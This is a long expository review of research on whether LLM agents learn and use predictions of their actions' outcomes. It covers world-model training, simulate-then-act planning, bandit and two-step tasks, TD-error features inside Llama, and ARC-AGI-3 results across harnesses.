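Learning to format output correctly explains little of the improvement from training a model to predict with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* trained another copy of the model on the same interactions for the same amount of time, but rewarded it only for well-formed output. This copy scored 15.1% on ALFWorld, compared with 13.0% for the untrained model and 32.6% for the model trained with the prediction reward. On τ²-Bench it scored 32.2%, barely above the untrained model's 31.9%. The model trained with the prediction reward did make fewer useless moves, but some of that improvement may come from knowing outcomes, since an agent that has learned that a command will produce "Nothing happens" has a good reason not to use it.

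Broader exploration is harder to rule out. According to Xu and colleagues, agents trained on the task reward alone visited an average of 8.1 different states per task, while agents first trained on prediction visited 9.7 in about the same number of turns. An agent that tries more things during training has more chances to find out what earns the reward. This could matter most when rewards are rare. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WebShop almost never earned a reward and ended at 4.0%, but reached 62.2% when prediction was added.

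Two results suggest that better exploration doesn't fully explain the benefit of prediction training. After prediction training alone, the agent's success doubled, yet it visited slightly fewer states per task than the untrained model (13.5 against 14.8), at about the same rate per turn. Xu and colleagues also merged the weights of a model trained only on prediction with those of a model trained only on the task reward. With no further training, success in unfamiliar settings rose from 71.9% to 78.7%. The task-reward model had explored without any help from prediction training, so better exploration during training can't explain that gain. The result depended on how they merged the weights, as a simpler method reached only 72.6%.

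Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model needed to see outcomes by training it to prefer the expert's actions over the alternatives without showing it what either led to. Its success rate on WebShop was 53.1%, compared with 47.3% for imitation alone and 58.6% with prediction. The comparison is imperfect because this training soon collapsed, and 53.1% is the best result from before the collapse. They also had a model explain the expert's actions without seeing any outcomes, and training on those explanations lowered success to 25.0%. When the model could compare the outcomes before explaining, success was 58.2%.

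The best test of whether extra text explains the gains comes from Lu and colleagues, who trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on corrupted data.

| Observations the model learned to predict | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None (task reward only) | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| Real ones, matched to the right actions | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| Real ones, shuffled among actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Random tokens | 69.8% | 60.8% |

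When the observations were shuffled, the model still trained on text from the environment, but most of the gain disappeared, so the text alone explains at most a small part of it. However, shuffling observations across a whole set of attempts also separates them from the situations in which they occurred. For example, the agent might walk to a desk and then read about the contents of a fridge. Some of the benefit of correct matching could therefore come from learning what usually happens in a given situation, whatever the agent does.

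A stricter control would shuffle outcomes only among actions tried in the same state. At the desk with three books, the model might learn that examining the drawer puts a book in its hand and that taking the book does nothing. The situations and texts would stay the same, and only the link between action and outcome would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues' data, with up to nine actions from each ALFWorld state, would suit this test well.

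## Choosing actions by simulating them first

Some of the training methods above leave no predictor running when the agent acts. Other systems make predictions before every action. The agent proposes several actions, a predictor works out what each would lead to, a scorer rates the predicted results, and the agent carries out the action with the best rating. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) sets out the procedure for agents that operate screens. With K candidate actions, it amounts to

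- predicted state k = W(current state, action k), for k = 1 to K
- choice = the action k with the highest score(predicted state k, goal)

where W is the world model.

Suppose an agent has to add the cheapest blue kettle in an online shop to the basket. The page lists blue kettles in order of popularity, and the agent proposes three clicks. Each click's score is the estimated chance of completing the task from the page it is predicted to lead to.

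| Candidate click | Predicted result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Add to basket" beside the first kettle | The basket contains a £34 kettle, which may not be the cheapest | 0.20 |
| "Sort by price" | The same blue kettles appear, cheapest first | 0.85 |
| "Buy now" beside the first kettle | The shop charges the saved card | 0.01 |

The agent clicks "Sort by price", reads the real page and repeats the process. If sorting also clears the colour filter, the prediction was wrong, but the agent can see this and recover. It could not recover so easily from a wrong prediction about "Buy now". Simulating actions also takes a lot of computation. This click took three predictions and three scores, and looking two clicks ahead with three candidates each time would take 3 + 9 = 12 predictions.

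A higher success rate wouldn't show that the predictions helped. Proposing three clicks gives the agent more chances to include a good one, and the scorer might rate "Sort by price" highest just from the words on the button. A fair comparison uses the same candidates and scorer but removes the predictions.

### Early systems

Reasoning via Planning (2023) used one language model as both the agent and the world model. According to *Seer* (2026), it combined the world model's predictions of what each action would lead to with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and explores the branches that score well more thoroughly.

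Two systems from 2024 simulated the results of actions on websites before choosing which to take. Web Agents with World Models trained a separate predictor because, according to *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), ordinary language models could not simulate those results accurately. The predictor described only what each action would change, and a second component scored each description. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that the system was competitive with agents that use tree search, at a much lower cost.

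WebDreamer instead prompted a language model to predict the result of each click, with no extra training. The survey reports that WebDreamer performed worse the further ahead it predicted, so its developers trained smaller, specialised predictors.

### Who makes the prediction

These systems differ in which component makes the prediction, and a success rate doesn't reveal the difference.

In some studies, the predictor is a simulator separate from the acting model, as in *Web Agents with World Models*. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026), another example, trains a predictor on Word, Excel and PowerPoint and uses it to guide an agent without changing the agent's weights. Success in these studies can't show what the acting model has learned about the effects of its actions, but it can show whether the model uses predictions well, if the model reads the prediction and chooses the action itself.

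In Reasoning via Planning and the prompted version of WebDreamer, a second copy of a language model predicts an action's outcome in a separate call. If the copy has the same weights as the acting model, success shows that those weights contain useful knowledge of outcomes. But the harness prompts the copy for the prediction and passes it to the scorer. Without the harness, the model might never use this knowledge.

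The acting model can also write its own prediction in the same text as its choice. This setup is the most relevant to whether a model uses its predictions to act, because the model can take the prediction into account when it chooses. But the prediction may still not influence the choice.

### When the simulator is perfect

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether models benefit from an outside simulator. They gave nine vision-language models four interactive tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding a place in a 3D home, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment in its current state. A model could try a move in the copy, see up to three images of what happened, then decide what to do in the real environment.

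The system prompt omitted the simulator, offered it, or told the model to use it before each real action. The table shows average success rates for six of the models.

| Model | Hidden | Optional | Forced | Episodes with any simulation, when optional | Simulations per episode, when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% | 4.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% | 9.7 |
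| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% | 12.3 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 99.6% | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% | 8.6 |

When the simulator was optional, six of the nine models did worse than without it, one did the same, and two (GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini) did slightly better. The paper's abstract reports a decline of up to 5%, but Llama-4-Maverick's average fell by 8 points. GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. Judging by the published rates, it probably played each game 64 times, so it won about eight more games on the frozen lake and five more in Sokoban, some of which could be luck.

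Qian and colleagues attribute the poor results to how the models used the simulator. The simulator was exact, so prediction errors can't explain them. They report that models misused about 15% of simulated outcomes. Some models kept replanning without making progress, and others simulated only the action they already favoured, so they never found a better one. Models that ran more simulations succeeded less often, though this may be partly because harder episodes prompt more simulation.

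All nine models did worse on average when forced to simulate, but the experiment's design may explain part of the drop. In the published algorithm, a simulation uses up a turn like a real move, and an episode ends after 15 turns. GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations in 14.4 turns, which left about two turns for real moves. Some models may have failed because they ran out of turns, and this could also have affected the condition where simulating was optional.

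The researchers also tested the models on four sets of questions about images, many of which involved spatial reasoning. The simulator for these questions was Wan2.1, a video generator whose predictions can be wrong. Five of the nine models used it for fewer than 1% of the questions, GPT-5 never used it, and having the option to use it changed no model's average accuracy by more than a point. In the interactive tasks, the models used the simulator in anywhere from 7% of episodes to nearly all of them. Low usage doesn't show that a model lacks foresight, because a model that already knows what a move will do has little reason to simulate it.

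The newest models in the study date from August 2025, and it included no Claude or Gemini models. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and didn't let them decide when to simulate. At each step of 360 desktop tasks, a model proposed three actions, and the same model then acted as a judge and picked one. To show the judge what each action would do, the software saved the state of the virtual computer, tried the action, took real screenshots and restored the saved state. Simulation happened separately, so it didn't use up the agent's moves.

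The next table gives success rates with a limit of 50 steps. In every row, the model had a tutorial for the task both when proposing actions and when judging them.

| What the judge received about the future | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.8% | 57.4% | 71.0% |
| The model's own text prediction, one step ahead | 40.2% | 54.0% | 71.7% |
| Real screenshots, one step ahead | 43.1% | 57.5% | 70.7% |
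| Real screenshots, three steps ahead | 47.5% | 58.0% | 72.3% |

Seeing the real future made almost no difference. The smallest model did worse with its own text predictions than with none, so mistaken predictions may have misled the judge. However, future screenshots did help Qwen3-VL-32B when there were no tutorials. A tutorial already explains what many of the actions do, so a prediction adds less. The results without tutorials are closer to what an agent would face if it had to learn the software on its own.

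Nguyen and colleagues found that a major cause of failure was that the model couldn't tell whether it had made progress or finished the task, even when given the real future screenshots. For example, the judge might be shown the right kettle in the basket and fail to recognise that the task is done. A better predictor wouldn't fix that. Both studies suggest that using predictions is a separate skill, which a model can lack even when the predictions are perfect.

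### When other people act too

An action's result may also depend on what others do. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) studied this in Diplomacy, a board game in which all players reveal their orders at the same time. An agent sampled several possible sets of orders, a language model predicted the board after each, and the agent chose the best set. This helped mainly when the model also knew the other players' orders. Without them, the model tended to overestimate how well plans would work in the real game.

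Choosing the plan with the best predicted outcome can make this optimism worse. If two plans are equally good but the model overestimates one, the agent will choose that one. Comparing more plans gives it more chances to make this mistake, unless the predictions are accurate or account for uncertainty about what the other players will do.

### When the acting model writes its own predictions

Prediction should be most useful when the environment gives no warning that something has gone wrong. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested language models on plans for 100 cooking tasks. In one example, a robot slices raw chicken and then uses the same unwashed board for salad vegetables. Every step works, so the robot gets no error message, but the meal is unsafe. The models had to write the whole plan without feedback.

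In one condition, the prompt made the model reason explicitly about the state of the kitchen before each action. Hidden failures of this kind fell by up to 72% on frontier models, but these runs also used higher reasoning settings, so longer reasoning may explain the improvement.

Asking the models to review a finished draft against a checklist was about as effective. It cut hidden failures per plan from 1.11 to 0.40 for GPT-5.4 and from 1.06 to 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.6. The checklist gave the models hints, since it mentioned food safety and mistakes in tracking the state. Even so, predicting each step doesn't seem to be the only way to avoid these failures.

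Training can also teach a model to compare possible futures before it acts. In *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), a model trained this way on only standard two-box Sokoban puzzles improved from 22% to 60% success on two-box puzzles designed so that a careless move causes trouble several steps later, and from 39% to 48% on three-box puzzles. The training may have taught it better moves as well as better foresight, so these results don't show how much each imagined future influenced the next move.

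### Predicting a score before seeing it

*WMLLM* (Li, Ran and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to design molecules. The model proposed a molecule, predicted five of its properties and an overall score, and then received the real values from an evaluator. The table shows the average best score over five runs of 3,000 evaluations each.

| Version | No prediction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one attempt at a time | 3.966 | 3.935 |
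| Qwen3-8B, one attempt at a time | 4.088 | 4.150 |
| Qwen3-8B, with tools and repeated attempts | 4.071 | 4.329 |

Prediction made a clear difference only when the model could use tools and revise its proposals over several turns. The other two differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Reinforcement learning raised the best score slightly further, to 4.385, with 80% of the reward based on the molecule's score and 20% on accurate prediction. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, scored only 4.172 without prediction or tools, so model size can't easily explain the gain.

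The paper calls its method "predict-then-act", but the published prompt has the model write a molecule, then its prediction, and then immediately call the evaluator. The prediction can therefore affect only the choice of the next molecule, because the prompt instructs the model to compare its prediction with the result before trying again. A predicted score of 3.9 and an actual score of 3.2, for example, would be a reason to revise the assumptions behind the last change.

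So the experiment is better evidence that predictions help a model learn from its mistakes than that the model uses them to choose between actions. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of predicting from the benefit of paying closer attention to the results. A control in which the model compares each result with the previous one, without predicting, could help separate the two.

### Working backwards from a change to its cause

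In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' *Beyond Prediction* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model writes a prediction before its final action, so the prediction can affect that action. At each turn, the model describes the state, infers which action caused the last change, proposes an action and predicts its result. It then commits to an action, which may differ from the one it proposed.

The researchers compared this with other versions of the same model, all trained by reinforcement learning on Sokoban, the frozen lake, navigation and robot-arm tasks. The version that reasoned freely before acting had an overall success rate of 17%. The version that described the current state and predicted the next one reached 56%, and adding the backward inference raised this to 76%. With more detailed rewards during training, these two versions reached 71% and 81%.

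The rise from 17% to 56% seems to be strong evidence that prediction helps, but the model also had to describe the current state, which may have helped by itself. The improvement was also very uneven, with success rising from 0% to 72% on the robot-arm tasks and by 11 to 13 points on each of the other three tasks.

The backward inference comes with a reward. The model scores every possible action from −5 to 5 according to how well it explains the change, and then

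reward = (score of the action taken − highest score of any other action) / 10

If the model moved right but scores "right" at −5 and "left" at 5, the reward is (−5 − 5)/10 = −1. The reward is high when the action's effect is easy to recognise, so it could also discourage moves that do nothing, such as pushing against a wall, without improving the model's predictions.

Liu and colleagues checked whether the model was working out causes. The model could instead look up its last action in the history, so they compared training with and without access to it.

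| Training | Sokoban | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction only | 41% | 43% |
| With backward inference, history visible | 39% | 40% |
| With backward inference, history hidden | 58% | 75% |

The benefit disappeared when the model could copy the answer, so the extra text alone doesn't explain it. It is less clear whether the backward reasoning or its reward was responsible. The paper describes its simpler version as trained without this reward, yet that version's success rates match those in the paper's tests of the reward. Increasing the reward's weight fivefold cut success on Sokoban from 58% to 29%.

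Inferring which action caused a change is also related to perception. But the model could choose only among its own possible actions and couldn't answer that something else had caused the change, so the experiment doesn't show that it can tell its own effects from other events.

### Does the written prediction affect the choice?

Neither *WMLLM* nor *Beyond Prediction* reports a test that changes only the written prediction. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) ran a similar test with statements about the current state. In its file-handling task, each history came in two versions, one with a file locked and one with it unlocked. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file. When the researchers gave it reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases.

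When they instead edited only the sentences about whether the file was locked, the move changed in just one case. The reasoning as a whole therefore affected the action, but its statements about the lock had almost no effect by themselves. Predictions could also have little effect by themselves, with the rest of the reasoning determining the action.

The timing of a prediction may matter too. Okcu and colleagues found that the more firmly their maze agent already favoured an action, the less an inserted sentence changed its choice (a correlation of −0.42). A prediction may therefore have little influence if the model writes it after settling on an action, even if it comes before the model acts.

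## Learning from feedback within a single session

A model's training text may already describe what many actions do in a kitchen game, an online shop or a terminal. To test whether the model can learn from acting, an experimenter can instead invent a few buttons and give each one a probability of producing a reward. The training text doesn't contain these probabilities, and the model's weights don't change during the test, so any improvement must come from the record of presses and rewards in the prompt. The training text may still explain how to play such games, so only the reward probabilities are certain to be new to the model.

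### Finding the best button

Psychologists and computer scientists call this a bandit task, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a version with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40% of the time, and the model received only the result of the button it pressed.

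A player who always presses the button with the highest average reward so far will often get stuck on a worse button. Suppose the player tries each button once, and the best button gives no reward while another does. The best button's average is now zero and the other's can never fall that low, so the player never returns to the best button. This happens in about 35% of games. To avoid it, the player has to keep trying buttons with lower averages.

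GPT-4 often got stuck too. In 5 of 10 runs with the simplest prompt, it never pressed the best button in the second half of a 100-round game. The player that always picks the button with the best average failed in this way 48% of the time, and a standard algorithm that explores failed 1% of the time. The problem didn't show in total winnings at first, because some runs happened to settle on the best button early. Over 500 rounds, GPT-4 earned much less than the standard algorithms.

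Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried many prompts, and GPT-4 explored well with only one combination. That prompt hinted that it should explore, made it reason before answering, and replaced the list of results with the number of presses and average payout for each button. In 40 games of 200 rounds each, GPT-4 went the whole second half without pressing the best button only 3% of the time, compared with 12% when it was given the raw list. This success was partly due to the harness, which did the counting for GPT-4. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) also found that GPT-4 and other older models often committed early to a worse option unless the prompt told them to explore.

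Exploration is relevant to prediction because a good reason to try an unfamiliar action is that its result will be useful later. In the Horizon task, a player sees four results from two slot machines and then chooses either once or six times. Trying the less familiar machine is worth more with six choices left, because the result can guide the next five. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models on seven psychology experiments. Nearly all of the seven best-known models earned more than people on the Horizon task while exploring less.

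*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) found the same weakness in newer models. People chose the less familiar machine 10 percentage points more often when they had six choices to make than when they had one. Given the same histories, eight models' preferences shifted by between −0.5 and 2.6 points. The result may not hold for the strongest models, because seven of the eight were open models with at most about 8 billion parameters (the other was an online model called Jev), and most of the eight return a choice without writing any reasoning.

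*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) reports that agents, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, distribute their measurements badly when the results are noisy. But the researchers switched reasoning off or set it to the lowest level, and the prompt didn't mention measurement error, so the models might do better with more reasoning and a prompt that mentions the error.

Several of Hou's models learned from feedback. In one task with two options, the better option changed from time to time without warning. Jev chose the better option 36.7% of the time in the first five trials after a change and 85.0% in trials 15 to 19. Two of the open models improved similarly. Another, Minitaur, chose the same option on all 800 trials.

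Hou also used a card-sorting test in which the player has to work out the sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. The open models got 25% to 32% of cards right, while guessing gives 25% and people averaged 50%. On a small sample of 74 decisions, Claude models that could reason before choosing scored 64% to 66%, compared with 19% to 43% for the open models. This suggests that reasoning before choosing matters a great deal, although the Claude models also differ in size and training.

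### Separating planning from repeating what paid

In a bandit task with payouts of 0 or 1, a button's average payout is also the probability that a press pays. An agent that keeps a score for each button and an agent that predicts outcomes therefore store the same number and make the same choices. The two-step task, which psychologists developed in 2011, distinguishes the two agents by putting another event between the action and the reward.

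In the version Coda-Forno and colleagues used, the player boards one of two spaceships, named after planets X and Y. The ship reaches the planet it is named after 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time. The player then trades with one of two aliens on the planet where the ship lands and gets treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly.

Suppose a player starts by estimating every chance of treasure at 50%. It boards the ship to X, lands on Y by accident, trades with an alien and gets treasure. If it repeats whatever led to treasure, it credits the ship to X. With a learning rate of 0.1, the score for that ship rises from 0.50 to 0.55 while the score for the ship to Y stays at 0.50, so the player boards the ship to X again.

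A planner gives the credit to the alien on Y, whose estimated chance of treasure rises to 0.55, and works out where each ship is likely to go:

- ship to X: 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.515
- ship to Y: 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.535

It therefore switches to the ship to Y. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes this switch as characteristic of a model-based strategy, which uses knowledge of the environment's transitions. The next table shows what each player tends to do after each kind of trip.

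| Last trip | Repeats what paid | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, treasure | Same ship | Same ship |
| Usual planet, junk | Other ship | Other ship |
| Unusual planet, treasure | Same ship | Other ship |
| Unusual planet, junk | Other ship | Same ship |

Only the unusual trips distinguish the two players. Coda-Forno and colleagues measured planning with a regression that amounts to comparing how treasure affects the chance of taking the same ship again (staying) after each kind of trip:

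planning = [P(stay | treasure, usual) − P(stay | junk, usual)] − [P(stay | treasure, unusual) − P(stay | junk, unusual)]

The two brackets are equal for a player that only repeats rewarded choices, so the result is zero. A planner makes the first bracket positive and the second negative, which gives a positive result.

Each model made 20 trips in each of 100 games. GPT-4 scored well above the human average on this measure, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones. Across five models, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the measure by 65%, and asking the model to identify the general principles first raised it by 119%.

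These results are good evidence that GPT-4 didn't just repeat rewarded choices, but weaker evidence that it had learned what its actions do. The prompt calls the ships "the spaceship to planet X" and "the spaceship to planet Y", so the model could tell from the names where each ship usually goes. It could also follow a simple rule, such as boarding the ship named after the planet where it last found treasure. If the ships had meaningless names, the model would have to learn their destinations from its own trips.

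Hou gave newer models the two-step task but reports only their average reward, which ranged from 0.49 to 0.55, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Average reward can't show whether the models planned, because Coda-Forno and colleagues note that planning and repeating earn the same average reward in this design.

### Learning more from good news than from bad

A model's choices can also show how much it learns from each result. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude 1.3 visit four imaginary casinos 24 times each. Each casino had two slot machines that paid either half a dollar or nothing. They then fitted a standard model of learning to its choices:

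new value = old value + learning rate × (payout − old value)

They allowed separate learning rates for results that were better and worse than expected. Over 50 runs, these averaged 0.87 and 0.10 respectively. Suppose Claude 1.3 estimates a machine's value at $0.25 and wins $0.50. Its estimate rises to about $0.47 and returns to $0.25 only after six losses in a row. People show the same bias less strongly, and Coda-Forno and colleagues found it in almost all of the best-known models they tested.

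The bias depended on who had acted. When the prompt also showed what the machine it had not chosen would have paid, Claude 1.3 learned more from bad news about that machine than from good news, so for both machines it gave more weight to results that supported its choice. When the prompt said that "someone else" had played, a single learning rate for good and bad news explained its choices best.

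The same payout therefore affected the model differently depending on whether the prompt attributed the action to the model or to another player. This is relevant to the fourth test, because an agent has to distinguish its own effects from other events. But the prompt stated who had acted, so the model didn't have to work that out. The learning rates may also be misleading, because a model that simply tends to repeat its earlier choices would appear to ignore bad news about them. Schubert and colleagues accept that some other process could produce the pattern.

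Uneven learning isn't necessarily a fault. Schubert and colleagues trained small networks by reinforcement learning to do well on these tasks, and the networks developed the same biases while earning more than Claude 1.3 or people. It is less clear whether recent language models share the bias. Hou tested newer models on a similar task. The best open model chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 75% for guessing, but those figures don't measure learning from good news and learning from bad news separately.

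### An error signal inside a model

In 2024, researchers also found signs of this kind of learning inside a language model. Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse things have turned out than the agent expected:

error = reward + γ × (best value available in the next state) − (value expected from the action)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent expects a value of 2 from going left. It goes left and receives no reward, but arrives somewhere with an expected value of 5. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. The agent raises its estimate of the value of going left before it has received any reward.

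In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal in Llama 3 70B. The model played a simplified two-step task in which each action always led to the same place. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into separate features, most of which are inactive at any one time. The activity of one feature, about two-fifths of the way through the model, correlated at 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of an algorithm fitted to the model's choices.

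When the researchers set that feature to zero before each choice, Llama earned significantly less and behaved less like the algorithm. Switching off a feature unrelated to the error in the same layer didn't make it behave less like the algorithm. In a second experiment, Llama read the moves of other agents in a 5 × 5 grid and predicted their next ones. Switching off four features that tracked the error made its predictions much worse, while switching off unrelated features had little effect.

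Targeted edits therefore worked here, unlike the targeted push in the maze study by Okcu and colleagues. Their success is good evidence that Llama uses something like an error signal when it learns from rewards in its prompt. But the signal measures how good an outcome is and doesn't predict what the outcome will be. The algorithm that best matched Llama's choices also stores a value for each action without predicting where the action leads. Demircan and colleagues compared this algorithm with a version based only on immediate reward and with simple repetition, but not with a planner, so the comparison can't show whether Llama planned.

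A third experiment had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through places that formed three clusters, and predicted each next place. After about 100 steps, its predictions were about as accurate as the random walk allowed. A successor representation records how often each place is likely to come up later. Llama's features resembled this more closely than a table of which place follows which (correlations of 0.62 and 0.49). Switching off a feature that tracked the error in a successor representation reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Llama learned what tends to come next, but it was only reading about the walk, so the experiment doesn't show that it learned what its own actions change.

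### Actions that have no effect

An agent should also be able to learn that an action does nothing. Psychologists test this in people with the contingency judgement task. Suppose 30 of 40 patients recover after taking a pill, and so do 30 of 40 who don't take it. The contingency is zero, but people often think the pill works. Psychologists call this the illusion of causality.

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024) adapted the task for language models by describing 20 to 100 such trials in words, always with a contingency of zero, and asking for a rating from 0 to 100. A high rating would show a false belief about cause. A rating of zero would be weaker evidence about agents, because a model can judge a list correctly and still keep using an action that does nothing.

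An agent that chooses its own actions also has to gather its own evidence. If it presses a button on 95 of 100 trials, it has only five trials from which to estimate what happens without a press, so it may misjudge the button's effect. The models that committed early to one button would be especially likely to make this mistake, even if they could judge a complete record correctly.

### Knowing what pays without knowing what happens

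A model can do well in a bandit task by continuing a pattern. If its prompt shows that button F gave a reward five times out of six, it may choose F because of that record without expecting F to do anything in particular. Balleine's outcome devaluation test is designed to detect this by making the outcome unwanted without mentioning the action. One search of research preprints found no such test on a language model, though one may have been run.

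The two-step task would suit this test if each planet supplied a different kind of treasure. A model could learn by trial and error that one ship usually leads to rubies and the other to gold. The experimenter would then tell the model that rubies are now worthless and offer the ships again without feedback. If the model had learned where the ships go, its first choice should be the ship that usually leads to gold.

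Even passing this test wouldn't show that the model had learned the transition function. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that an agent with a successor representation can also adapt when only the rewards change. It remembers that a ship usually leads to rubies, and can combine that with the rubies' new value without working through the trip step by step.

The experimenter can tell these agents apart by changing where the actions lead. Suppose the model learns that the two ships have swapped routes, but hasn't travelled on either since. A planner can work out the new destinations at once, while an agent that relies on its old successor representation will board the wrong ship until it has made some new trips. Llama's features looked more like a successor representation than a table of transitions, so it might adapt when rubies become worthless but still fail when the ships swap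 routes.

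## Unfamiliar games whose rules must be found by acting

The spaceship task explained the choices and the treasure, and the ships' names hinted at where they went. By contrast, ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 short games without instructions. The player can learn what the controls do, what the objects are and how to win only by acting and watching what changes.

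### How the games work

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based games on a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last action or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, but in some games guards patrol as the player moves, whichever way it goes, so the player still has to work out which changes are its own doing.

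The designers left letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games, and they tried to make the games unlike existing ones. A player needs only basic ideas, for example that objects persist and collide and that some pursue goals.

Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones add new mechanics or combine old ones. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an early version of the game ls20. On level 1, the player has to change the shape of a key so that it opens the exit. Level 2 adds pellets that top up a limited supply of moves. On level 3 the key's colour matters too, so memorising the moves that won level 1 would not help. By level 8, the player can see only part of the map.

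The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level, so a typical player may well get stuck.

### Scoring by the number of actions

For each completed level, the score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline, which is roughly the median among the people who completed that level:

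level score = min(1.15, human actions / agent's actions)²

In ARC Prize's example, an agent that takes 100 actions where people need 10 scores (10/100)² = 1%. In practice, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as people need, so any completed level earns at least 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 5 a weight of 5. Suppose an agent matches people on level 1, takes twice as many actions as people on levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

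(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%

The agent completed three of the five levels, but its score is low because it was slow and missed the levels with the most weight. An agent can earn extra credit for beating people on a level, but its score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed, which here is 40%.

Every action counts against the score, whether the player is exploring or carrying out a plan, but thinking does not. An agent that tries everything may therefore complete some levels and still score very little. A high score suggests that the agent either learned the rules from only a few outcomes or guessed them accurately before acting.

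### From under 1% to 99.9%

At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the best of four leading models. An agent could get roughly the same score by matching people on the first level of about five of the 55 test games and completing nothing else. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave an earlier figure of 0.25% for the same model, calculated when the baseline was still the second-best of ten players.

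The scores then rose quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

The two results come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. To save space, it summarises the earlier part of long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

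| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". That setting should leave little private reasoning to keep, so better handling of the history may explain much of the gain.

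At maximum effort with this harness, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now finds that once a leading model has understood a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even in games they solved.

### Why memory matters so much

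As in the bandit tasks, anything a model learns during a game has to stay in its context. Suppose it clicks a spot on move 3 and a bar rotates. To use this on move 60, it needs either the record of move 3 or a note of the rule it inferred. A model with neither has to experiment again, which uses up actions.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness of the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most 42 frames could fit. By level 3, the model could easily have lost a rule it had discovered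 on level 1.

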